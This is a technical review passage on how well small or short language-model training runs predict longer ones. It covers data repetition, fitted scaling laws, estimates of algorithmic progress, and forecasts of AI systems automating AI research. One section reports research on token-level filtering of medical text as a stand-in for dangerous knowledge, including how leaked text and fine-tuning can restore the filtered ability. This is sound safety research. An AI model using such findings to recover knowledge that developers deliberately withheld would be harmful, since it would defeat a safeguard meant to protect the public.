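Suppose the team planning a 3-billion-parameter model must choose between two filters. The loose one leaves 3 trillion tokens, enough for the whole target run. The strict one leaves only 100 billion, but each token is worth 1.5 tokens of the loose text the first time the model trains on it. The next table applies the corrected loss formula to the effective number of tokens. A minus sign means the strict filter gives the lower loss.

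| Tokens processed | Passes over the strict text | Worth in tokens of loose text | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 0.4 | 60 billion | −0.038 |
| 300 billion | 3 | 431 billion | −0.016 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 1.2 trillion | −0.005 |
| 3 trillion | 30 | 2.1 trillion | +0.008 |

The ranking of the filters reverses at about 1.5 trillion tokens, or fifteen passes. The strict filter would win clearly in the team's first-round test, which uses 500 million parameters and 40 billion tokens. It would also win in the confirmation run on 300 billion tokens, although that run has 600 tokens per parameter, more than the target would have when the ranking reverses. FineWeb's longer tests, at 350 billion tokens, would wrongly favor the strict filter too. To reproduce the target's shortage of text, a test has to match its number of passes rather than its tokens per parameter, because a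 small model reaches a high ratio with little text.

The team can do that by shrinking the supply of text along with the run. The confirmation run is a tenth as long as the target run, so it should draw on a tenth of each collection, or 10 billion strict tokens and 300 billion loose ones. It then makes thirty passes over the strict text, as the target run would, and by the same calculation the loose filter wins by 0.019 nats. Even the 40-billion-token test could show the reversal if it used 1.3 billion strict tokens.

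Such a test is still not an exact miniature. Sampling a collection also removes most of its duplicates, and Wang and colleagues list the choice of samples for repeated training as an open problem. Model size matters too, according to Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*. In their formula, the loss depends on

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ,

where D counts every token processed and U only the distinct ones. As h grows, the loss rises from its unavoidable minimum towards that of a model that has learned nothing. The first two terms do the same work as in the 2022 formula. The third describes overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text and does worse on new text. Longer training can't reduce this term because it doesn't contain D. It grows with N, so a collection that is large enough for a small test model can be too small for the target.

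Bryant and Liu compared their formula with five others on nine sets of runs. They held out the runs with the most compute or the most distinct data and predicted them from the rest. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests, including both tests on the repeated-text runs of Muennighoff and colleagues. Of the five published sets of language models they used, only that one includes repeated text, so the overfitting term still needs testing on larger models. The formula's constants also apply to only one dataset and training setup, so a team comparing two filters would have to fit the formula separately for each filter.

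Neither *DataDecide* nor the study of learning rates tests a serious shortage of text, so their results apply best when every dataset is large enough for the target run. The longest runs in *DataDecide* used 100 billion tokens, probably too few for much repetition in most of its recipes. Before testing filters, a team should calculate how many passes the target run would make over the text each filter keeps. Up to about four passes, an ordinary short test is reasonable. Beyond that, the team should shrink the datasets in the short test so that text repeats as it would in the target run, or consider a filter of medium strictness, which might beat both a stricter and a looser one.

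### Filters for dangerous knowledge

Some developers filter training text for safety, to stop a model from learning things such as how to make biological weapons. They want to make the model worse at one subject without making it worse at others. Training length matters in a different way here, because every filter misses some of the text it is meant to remove, and a longer run exposes the model to more of that text.

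Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in FineWeb-Edu. In one version, the model still reads these tokens but doesn't learn to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaces them. For comparison, Rathi and Radford also removed whole documents that a classifier judged to be medical.

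Filtering single tokens worked better because it raised the loss on biology less for the same loss on medical text. After further training to answer multiple-choice questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable drop in their scores on subjects outside biology and medicine. The placeholder method was also harder to undo than a leading technique for removing knowledge after training. Restoring the medical loss by training on medical text took 13 times as many tokens.

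With the placeholder method, the 1.8-billion-parameter model had the medical loss that an unfiltered model would reach with about 7,000 times less compute. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. The main result is that both factors grew with model size. The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks, because the matching unfiltered model appears to lie below the measured range. By the 6ND estimate, the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest.

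All these models were compute-optimal. At twenty tokens per parameter, the largest was trained on about 36 billion tokens and the smallest on 1.2 billion. The amount of medical text the filter missed must therefore have grown about thirtyfold from the smallest model to the largest, yet the filter's relative effect became stronger. This is evidence that the missed text doesn't quickly cancel the filter's effect when model size and training data grow together.

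The experiment doesn't show what happens when a model of the same size trains for much longer. At about 1,040 tokens per parameter, the median for released models of this size, the largest model would process 52 times as much text. The token classifier had an F1 score of 0.894, an average of the share of medical tokens it finds and the share of its marked tokens that are medical. If the two shares were equal, it missed about a tenth of the medical tokens, so the long filtered run would process about five times as much medical text as the unfiltered model did at 1x. Some of this text would be harmless because the labels contain mistakes, and a model may learn less from scattered fragments than from complete articles. But the filtered model could still gain more medical knowledge than the unfiltered model in the experiment, even if it stayed far behind an unfiltered model trained for as long.

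Two other results suggest that leaks matter. When Rathi and Radford added mistakes to the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. When they started filtering only after 40% of training, the filter's effect on the compute factor was about ten times smaller. Early exposure to medical text evidently still affected the models later, whereas small models forgot benchmark questions during longer training.

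Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse for very capable models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses or from material that a user supplies in the prompt. They discuss this as a matter of scale, but the concern also applies to training a model of fixed size for longer. A direct test would train two models with 224 million parameters to 1,000 tokens per parameter, one with the filter and one without. Each run would take about 3×10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4×10²⁰ for their largest run, the 1.8-billion-parameter model at 1x. The test would show whether the gap in medical loss holds and how much medicine the filtered model eventually learns.

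## Testing whether a result will carry over to a longer run

A team with a promising result at 1x can measure how the gain changes over a range of runs that use less compute than the target run, use the trend to predict the gain in a longer run that fits its compute budget, and then train that run to check the prediction. It can't repeat the result at the target's size and length, because that would take as much compute as the target run.

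### Following the gain to longer training

The gain from a change is the baseline's final loss minus the final loss with the change, for models of the same size. The team trains both versions at two or more additional ratios of training tokens to parameters and at several model sizes, adjusting batch size and weight decay for each training length. Comparing runs of the same size then shows how longer training affects the gain.

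If the change alters only A and B in the loss formula, then

gain = a/N^α + b/D^β,

where a is the amount by which the change lowers A, and b the amount by which it lowers B. Either can be negative. The exponents can come from a fit to the baseline, which leaves two unknown numbers for ordinary least squares to find. It is safer to fit the gain directly than to fit a separate law to each version and subtract, because errors common to both versions cancel before the fit.

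The published losses for latent feedback allow a test of this method. For the 271-million-parameter model, latent feedback had the higher loss in all three of the shortest comparisons. The last column of the table gives the gain calculated from a fit to those three alone, with β = 0.366 from the corrected formula.

| Tokens per parameter | Measured gain | Fit to the first three |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.022 | −0.022 |
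| 19 | −0.010 | −0.011 |
| 38 | −0.004 | −0.003 |
| 76 | +0.003 | +0.002 |
| 152 | +0.008 | +0.007 |
| 265 | +0.012 | +0.010 |

A fit to three results in which latent feedback was behind predicts that it will move ahead at about 56 tokens per parameter. The measured crossing is between 38 and 76 tokens per parameter.

The same method fails for Muon. Fitted to Muon's lead over AdamW at 1x, 2x and 4x on the smallest model, the formula predicts a lead of 0.012 nats at 8x and 0.001 at 16x, but Wen and colleagues measured 0.022 and 0.015. Muon's lead shrank quickly at first and then more slowly than the formula predicts, so a team that trusted the fit would have wrongly dropped Muon. The team could not have seen this from the three short runs, so the last step has to be a real run.

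### How well small runs predict a long one

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) tested how far a fitted scaling law extrapolates in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three public text collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb). The smaller models covered ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. The team chose the settings by first training 435 small models at 20 tokens per parameter, and didn't retune them for the other ratios.

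They assumed that α and β are equal and rewrote the 2022 formula in terms of compute C and the ratio M = D/N:

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) / C^η,

where η is half of α, and a and b are now rescaled versions of A and B. At any fixed ratio the bracket is a constant. The loss above the minimum therefore falls as the same power of compute at every ratio, and overtraining changes only the level of the line. Their measured lines were roughly parallel, as the formula requires.

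They fitted the law to five runs: four model sizes at 20 tokens per parameter, and the smallest size again at 320. Together these runs took 2.4×10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 100 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. The law predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, although that run used about 300 times as much compute as the five runs combined. The error was also 0.7% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter.

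An error of 0.7% is small enough for planning a budget but too large for choosing between two options. The law predicts a loss of about 2.54 for the 900-billion-token run, so 0.7% is 0.018 nats. That is about as large as Muon's lead over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and 1x, and more than four times its lead at 8x. Two laws with errors of that size could easily rank the options wrongly, unless both erred in the same direction.

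The 0.7% error also comes from a favourable case, in which Gadre and colleagues measured the loss on C4. The 2024 version of *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* reports an error of 15.4% for the same long run on text from RedPajama, the collection the model was trained on. The model did better than predicted, and the researchers suspect this is because a longer run is more likely to include near-copies of the test passages. Predictions also failed for models trained on English text and tested on programming code. Runs at 5 tokens per parameter did not fit the trend, perhaps because the team had tuned batch size and warm-up only at 20 tokens per parameter.

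### From loss to benchmark scores

To predict accuracy, Gadre and colleagues fitted a second curve, which relates a model's loss to its average share of wrong answers on 17 benchmarks:

error = p − q × e^(−r × L).

The fit included only benchmarks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored at least 10 points above chance. It needed one more run, of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which raised the total compute to 2.7×10²⁰ FLOP, or about 1,000 A100 hours.

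For the 6.9-billion-parameter models, the predicted average error was off by 0.14% with C4, 0.05% with RedPajama and 2.9% with RefinedWeb, in relative terms. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, it was off by 3.6%. The accuracy of the RedPajama prediction is probably luck, because without the 1.4-billion-parameter run it would have been off by 10.6%.

Individual benchmarks were much harder to predict than the average. On HellaSwag, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text. A team that cares about a particular skill therefore can't rely on this method. Even the average is a coarse guide for ablations, where two versions often differ by a point or less.

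Models trained on C4 had the lowest loss on C4 text but no matching advantage on benchmarks, so the curve that predicts accuracy from loss has to be fitted separately for each training dataset. An ablation that compares datasets by a single loss and uses the same curve to predict accuracy for all of them can pick the wrong dataset.

### Why runs at one ratio can't separate size from text

Many teams test a change at several model sizes, all at 1x. As with the scales in *DataComp-LM*, agreement between the sizes doesn't show whether the result will carry over to a longer run.

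The reason is algebraic. When every run has D = kN, the loss formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(kN)^β.

If α and β are equal, this simplifies to

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α.

The runs determine the sum A + B/k^α but not how it divides between A and B. For example, two laws can both have E = 1.8 and exponents of 0.35, while one has A = 494 and B = 1,411 and the other has A = 742 and B = 705.

| Parameters | Both laws at 20 tokens per parameter | First law at 500 | Second law at 500 |
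|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.37 | 2.84 | 3.10 |
| 1 billion | 2.50 | 2.26 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.06 |

Runs at 20 tokens per parameter cannot distinguish these laws, however many are done, but at 500 tokens per parameter the losses they predict for a 1-billion-parameter model differ by 0.12 nats.

The gain from a change is ambiguous in the same way. Under the first law, cutting A by 10% lowers the loss as much as cutting B by 10% at 20 tokens per parameter, whatever the model's size. In longer runs, only the gain from cutting A lasts.

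Real exponents differ slightly, but in practice too little for even a wide range of model sizes to separate the two terms. When the model becomes ten times larger, the ratio between the terms changes by only 15% with the exponents published in 2022, and by 4% with the corrected ones. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) quantified the effect on a fit in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. They used the condition number, which compares how firmly the data determine the best-known and the least-known combination of A and B. When all runs use the same number of tokens per parameter, it grows as one over the square of the gap between the exponents. For 14 model sizes at 20 tokens per parameter, they calculated that the uncertainty in A would be about 10,000 times that in the combined coefficient.

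A team that has runs at only one ratio should therefore report the combined coefficient and make no claim about how much of the loss comes from model size. The failed *DataDecide* fit used runs at only one ratio.

Gadre and colleagues avoided the problem with a single run. Four of the five runs behind their loss law used 20 tokens per parameter. The fifth, an 11-million-parameter model trained at 320 tokens per parameter, made it possible to fit a and b separately, and it took about 5 A100 hours. One such run is weak evidence, though, especially since embeddings and the output layer make up nearly 90% of that model's parameters. The fitted constants imply a compute-optimal ratio of between 3 and 7 tokens per parameter, depending on the dataset, but the team's own runs at 5 were clearly worse than those at 10 to 80. A law that predicts losses well can therefore still be wrong about how to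 divide compute between parameters and training tokens.

### What the experiments with varied ratios found

To test the effect of varying the ratio of tokens to parameters, Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models, with 5 million to 77 million parameters, on five text collections. They compared two designs with similar numbers of runs. The narrow design used twelve ratios, all between 1 and 5. The wide design combined ten model sizes with twelve amounts of text, which gave ratios of up to about 55. They fitted four kinds of scaling law to each design and used the fits to predict the results of runs slightly larger or longer than those in either design.

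The wide design predicted better than the narrow one in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, with a typical error of 0.156 compared with 0.237. The narrow design had fitted its own runs more closely, so the closeness of the fit was a misleading guide to how well it would predict. The 1,500 comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from repeating the curve fitting 30 times for each of 50 combinations of text, law and training stage, all based on the same trained models. The wide design had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations.

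Kricheli and colleagues also checked whether 24 published designs spread their ratios widely enough to keep the condition number below 100. Eleven passed, including the 2022 study. Of the thirteen that failed, three used only one ratio, and most of the others missed by less than a factor of four. Kricheli and colleagues take these near misses to mean that the split is weakly determined, not that the fit is useless.

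Their models were very small and mostly trained on far less text than 1x. In a preliminary experiment with ratios of 10 to 15, the wide design did better in only 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. They also reanalysed ten public collections of training runs, some with models above 1 billion parameters. At the same limit of 100, wide selections of runs predicted better than narrow ones in only 47% to 50% of cases, but every narrow selection included more than one ratio. The algebra gives a firm reason to include at least two well-separated ratios, but it is still unclear how much a wider spread improves predictions for models of useful size.

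Their recipe for a new design is to choose two ratios far apart, such as 20 and 400, train the same range of model sizes at both, and divide the runs evenly. They calculate that adding a third ratio between the two makes the split slightly less precise for the same number of runs. But it lets the team check whether the formula has the right shape, and the Muon example shows how much that can matter.

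### A grid and its cost

In the worked example, the team reserved 1.8×10²¹ FLOP for confirmation. Suppose one change won at 1x with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. The table lists the tokens and compute needed for one run at each combination of four model sizes and three token-to-parameter ratios.

| Parameters | 20 tokens per parameter | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1 billion, 3.0×10¹⁷ | 5 billion, 1.5×10¹⁸ | 25 billion, 7.5×10¹⁸ |
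| 100 million | 2 billion, 1.2×10¹⁸ | 10 billion, 6.0×10¹⁸ | 50 billion, 3.0×10¹⁹ |
| 200 million | 4 billion, 4.8×10¹⁸ | 20 billion, 2.4×10¹⁹ | 100 billion, 1.2×10²⁰ |
| 400 million | 8 billion, 1.9×10¹⁹ | 40 billion, 9.6×10¹⁹ | 200 billion, 4.8×10²⁰ |

The bottom-right cell takes the most compute, about 60% of the total, so the team leaves it out of the fit and uses it as the check. The other eleven cells take 6.2×10²⁰ FLOP for the baseline and the change together, and the check takes 9.6×10²⁰. With the 2022 exponents, the condition number of the eleven cells is about 33, well under the limit of 100. The first-round result at 1 billion parameters adds another point to the fit with no extra compute.

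The remaining compute, about 2.2×10²⁰ FLOP, is enough to run both versions with a second seed in the nine cells that need the least compute, and at half and double the learning rate for the smallest model at 500 tokens per parameter. The whole plan has 46 runs and would take roughly 7,000 A100 hours at the speeds given for similar models in the 2024 version of the study by Gadre and colleagues. Taking all three lengths of each model from one run with a constant learning rate would save only about 15% of the tokens and would force all three to use the same batch size.

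The check separates explanations that look alike at 1x. Suppose the gain with 400 million parameters is 0.020 nats at 20 tokens per parameter. If the change only makes learning from text more efficient, the corrected formula predicts a gain of 0.006 in the check and 0.002 in the target run. If it only makes better use of parameters, the formula predicts 0.020 and 0.010. With a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 0.002, the difference between one run with the change and one without has a standard error of about 0.003. The check can therefore distinguish a gain of 0.006 from one of 0.020, but not from one of 0.010.

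Before training the check run, the team should write down its prediction and a range. A close fit to the grid doesn't reliably show how wide that range should be. In Videau and colleagues' own runs, the additive formula explained 99.2% of the variation within the fitted range but missed three much larger runs by 5.2% on average. Adding their extra exponent reduced the average miss to 0.7%. A team can fit both formulas to each version and treat the difference between the two predicted gains as the minimum uncertainty.

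They also tested a layout in which only the small models train for long and the larger ones train briefly. It needed about a tenth of the compute of a full grid, but their formula's average error for longer runs on the Farseer data rose from 0.88% to 1.35%. The additive formula did much worse with this layout, so a team that saves compute this way shouldn't rely on that formula alone.

If the gain in the check falls within the predicted range, the team has some reason to extend the trend to the target. The target has 7.5 times as many parameters and 15 times as many tokens as the check, so its prediction needs a wider range. If the gain in the check falls outside the predicted range, the team should set the formula aside and rely on the gains it measured at the longest run lengths.

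### One long run instead of a grid

The same compute would be enough for the two confirmation runs proposed earlier, one for the baseline and one for the change, each with 500 million parameters and 300 billion tokens. These runs are somewhat closer to the target than the check in the grid, and their result doesn't depend on any formula. They are the better choice if the team only needs to rank the two options and expects a gain well above the noise.

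The long pair alone gives one difference and no trend. If the gain was 0.020 nats at 1 billion parameters and 1x, and is 0.006 in the long pair, both the size and the length have changed, so the team can't tell how much each contributed to the drop or whether the gain is still shrinking. The grid provides this information, but its longest run has a third fewer tokens.

If several changes look promising, the team won't have enough compute to run either plan for all of them. It can start by training only the 100-million-parameter row of the grid. The three lengths in that row take 7.4×10¹⁹ FLOP for the baseline and one change, which is less than a single first-round run. Each additional change takes half as much because the baseline runs can be reused. The team can then save the larger test for a change whose gain holds up in the longer runs, or whose deficit shrinks quickly.

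### What a report of an ablation should state

Readers who want to apply a published result to a longer run need details that many summaries leave out, such as which checkpoints were used in the fit. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models, with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, on 350 billion tokens each, and used the lower-envelope method to estimate how the best model size grows with compute. The exponent was 0.46 when they used all the checkpoints, 0.80 when they used only those past 120 billion tokens, and 0.60 when they used checkpoints after a cooldown.

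A report of an ablation should therefore state:

- the number of parameters, tokens and tokens per parameter in every run, and whether the count includes embeddings and inactive experts;
- what the two versions had in common, such as tokens, training compute, parameters or running time;
- the number of distinct tokens in each dataset, and how many passes the test and the target would make over them;
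- the learning-rate schedule, including its planned length and final value, and whether any result comes from an unfinished run;
- which settings the team tuned for each version, and at what size and length;
- the number of seeds and the spread between them;
- the loss of both versions at every length tested, including lengths at which the change did worse, so that readers can calculate both the gain in nats and the speedup;
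- the text used to measure the loss, and the score that guessing would give on each benchmark;
- for a fitted law, the formula, the runs it used, the constants with all their decimals, and the error on runs left out of the fit;
- the longest run that tested the claim, and any prediction that the team made before training it.

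## What forecasts of AI progress take from short runs

Developers run ablations to decide whether to adopt a change, while forecasters want to know the combined effect of all such changes, because better methods let a laboratory reach the same capability with less compute. To compare gains from different changes and years, forecasters express each gain as a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much training compute the old method would need to match the new one. A change with a multiplier of 2 helps as much as doubling training compute. Forecasters calculate a laboratory's effective compute by multiplying its actual training compute by the multipliers gained since some starting year.

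### From a loss difference to a multiplier

Suppose an ablation on a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.020 nats without using more compute. By the corrected loss formula, the text term is 0.356 nats of the baseline's loss. To match the change with a model of the same size, the old method has to bring that term down to 0.336, which takes

(0.356/0.336)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 1.17

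times as much text. Compute rises in proportion, so the multiplier is 1.17.

The next table repeats the calculation for a gain of 0.020 nats in other runs. In the third column, the old method uses more text to train the same model. In the last column, model size and text increase in the same proportion.

| Baseline run | Loss | Multiplier, same model size | Multiplier, same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
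| 1 billion parameters, 20 tokens per parameter | 2.53 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 1 billion, 1,000 tokens per parameter | 2.26 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 billion, 20 tokens per parameter | 2.13 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 billion, 1,000 tokens per parameter | 2.01 | 8.7 | 1.8 |

The same difference in loss is equivalent to 17% more compute in the first run and up to 8.7 times as much in the last. This is because each further reduction takes more compute as loss nears its minimum, and a model trained on a lot of text gains little from more. Real gains also change with model size and run length, as Muon's did, so a multiplier from one short run can be too high or too low for a long one. Applying a single multiplier across scales in a forecast means assuming that the gain shrinks in proportion to the rest of the reducible loss.

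### Estimates from published models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published scores on three standard texts for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, and ran few experiments of their own. They then fitted a version of the 2022 loss formula in which the value of each parameter and token grows by a constant percentage every year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year. The 95% interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, and the published version of the paper gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

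Extended over 2014 to 2023, this rate gives a total multiplier of about 22,000. Ho and colleagues warn that no comparison in their data shows a gain that large, and that some methods may help only at large scale. Better methods also tended to arrive with bigger budgets, so their effects are hard to separate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho later accepted the criticism that the fit treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date. Dropping that assumption might make the rate as much as nine times slower.

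### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the total gain from algorithmic progress through experiments. They changed one component at a time in a small Transformer trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM architecture, gave a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes together gave only 7.9. Forecasters who multiply published gains can therefore overstate the total even when each figure is right.

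The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and fitted a power law to the lowest loss at each amount of compute C. The part of the loss above an assumed minimum of 1.9 nats fell as C^−0.067 for the LSTM, C^−0.089 for a Transformer without the later improvements, and C^−0.093 for a modern one. The two Transformers stayed fairly close together, while the LSTM fell further behind as compute grew. Its disadvantage rose from a factor of 7.9 at one loss level to 29 at a lower one.

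Gundlach and colleagues get a total multiplier of 3,360 when they extrapolate to 1.3×10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the move from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's allocation a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. The first two make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the multiplier for the whole decade might have been 20.

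The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% can put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even when the curve is fixed to match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The answer also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. Under the published fits, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match the older Transformer trained with 1.3×10²² FLOP, but that Transformer would need about 1/230 as much compute to match an LSTM trained with 1.3×10²² FLOP. The choice of reference method matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues take a series of growing mixture-of-experts models and find that the series' multiplier rises by about 63% a year against LSTMs but stays at 2 against ordinary Transformers.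 The figure of 2 may be too low, since Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by J. Tillman, cites studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts designs also grows with compute.

### The change of allocation as a gain in efficiency

Dividing compute better between parameters and text is itself a training improvement, and its compute multiplier can be calculated from the loss formula. Gundlach and colleagues assume the 2022 formula is true, calculate the loss of a model sized by Kaplan's rule, and work out how much compute Hoffmann's rule would need to reach the same loss. Their multiplier is about 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.8 at 10²¹, 3.7 at 1.3×10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. A team comparing the two rules at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have found no difference, because the models the rules recommend at that scale perform almost equally well.

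Ho and colleagues estimated a multiplier of only 1.75 for the same change in models like GPT-2, and 4 for PaLM, whose budget was about 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP. They compared the losses predicted by the two laws, whereas the later study used the 2022 law to evaluate both rules. Developers didn't follow Kaplan's rule exactly, so neither figure shows what they actually gained. At GPT-3's budget, the rule gives about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The formula for the multiplier gives 11 for that split and 3 for the one GPT-3's developers chose.

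### Newer measurements on small models

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separates the effect of better text from that of better training methods. The researchers chose one open model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They used the compute-optimal model size for each combination and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since losses on different texts aren't comparable. To get a multiplier, they found the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or collection matched the older one's score.

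Over the six years, improvements in text produced a 12-fold compute gain, and improvements in model recipes produced a 3.7-fold gain. The newest text and recipe together produced a gain of about 15-fold over the oldest pair, or 1.57-fold a year, which is a third of the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would give. Patel and Han found that the effects of text and recipe on benchmark scores are mostly additive, but the compute gains evidently can't be multiplied.

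| Estimate | What it compares | Total multiplier | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Published models, 2014–2023 | 22,000 | About 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM against later methods, 2012–2023, extrapolated to 1.3×10²² FLOP | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and text together, 2019–2025, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 15 | 1.57 |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a fourth figure of about 2.5 times a year. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700, according to the paper. Ho's own guess in Epoch AI's essay is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That guess includes training after the main run, such as teaching models to reason, which the three studies in the table leave out.

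Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is lower than the 2024 figure of 3. Some improvements help only in larger models or with longer contexts, and others make a model cheaper to use, which their test doesn't count. Small scale could also inflate their figure for text, because a small model has little capacity to spare for useless pages, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Both experimental studies compare models at their compute-optimal length, so neither measures how much of the progress remains when a model is trained on several hundred tokens per parameter, as released models are.

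### Can small experiments support automated research?

The same uncertainty affects forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research, improve training methods, use the better methods to build better AI researchers, and repeat the cycle without any new chips. The automated researchers could write far more experiments than people do, but would have to run them on the same hardware. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls it a key crux whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

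The number of experiments a laboratory can run depends on how much compute each one uses. If its research compute is a third of what its largest training run takes, it can do 33 experiments at 1% of that run's compute, or more than 300,000 at a millionth.

Tom Davidson makes the case for small experiments in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability with the same chips. Sceptics reply that only experiments near the frontier count, and that these grow in size as fast as the largest training runs. Davidson answers that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of a full run. He adds that, if the sceptics were right, progress should also have slowed over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew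 much faster than the world's supply of AI chips and near-frontier experiments became scarcer. He also argues that progress needs only one route that avoids large experiments, such as better experimental design or improvements made after training.

The opposing argument is that some gains grow with scale. If the most valuable changes look modest or even harmful in a small model, small experiments will miss them. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ho suspects that some ideas had no useful small-scale version. For example, training a model of GPT-2's size to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

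A second limit is that even after researchers find a method whose benefit grows with compute, they need larger training runs to get that benefit. Better experiments can't remove this limit, and it weakens Davidson's historical argument. If a few methods applied at ever larger scale produced most of the measured progress, that progress could continue while near-frontier experiments grew scarcer, but it would slow down once training budgets stopped growing.

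*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses laboratories' spending to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff, based on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing compute, whereas at 0 they achieve nothing unless compute also increases.

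The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58 when compute is counted in FLOP. As FLOP became cheaper relative to wages, laboratories bought so many more that wages took a smaller share of spending, which suggests that compute can replace labor. The estimate falls to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0, when compute is counted in near-frontier experiments. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet laboratories still spent a growing share on compute.

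The second model probably describes the sceptics' position better, but its data are too weak to support it. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported ratio of research to training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every firm and year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run is constant in their data, although they were trying to estimate what happens when that number changes. Their model also includes a factor for how far results extrapolate. If an experiment with a thousandth of the frontier's compute is as informative as a full run, the factor is 1,000. A constant factor, however large, doesn't affect whether compute eventually becomes the limit. Extrapolation could affect that only if small experiments became steadily more informative.

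The history of the two largest gains suggests small runs can reveal more than sceptics fear, if researchers measure a trend. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took only three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip, and showed the LSTM falling behind at a growing rate. The better allocation had no advantage at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but Porian and colleagues later recovered it from runs of about that size or smaller. Both teams knew what they were looking for, though. Researchers who don't would have to measure trends for thousands of ideas, most of them useless, at several ratios and sizes.

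The two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments. Davidson puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10% to 40%. Ho thinks limited compute will probably prevent such a gain, but still gives it about a 15% chance. Cunningham and colleagues ask only whether AI research is already accelerating itself. In their model, it would be if a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that it is growing.

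### Agents that tune small models

AI agents already run ablations of this kind. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent work for two days on the training code of a small language model, as Fortune (2026) reported. The agent changed the code, trained the model for five minutes, kept the change if the loss improved, and started again. It ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy applied all 20 to a model with twice as many layers, and the time to reach GPT-2's level fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to the newsletter The AI Corner.

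That is a multiplier of about 1.12 on code Karpathy had already tuned by hand. At the rate of 1.57 a year that Patel and Han measured on small models, it is worth about three months of progress. The test on the larger model matters most, because the best of 700 short runs are bound to include some that did well by luck. But the larger model was tiny by current standards, and five-minute runs favour changes that speed up early learning, whose advantage tends to shrink. The result shows that an agent can find real improvements with little compute and transfer them to a model one step larger.

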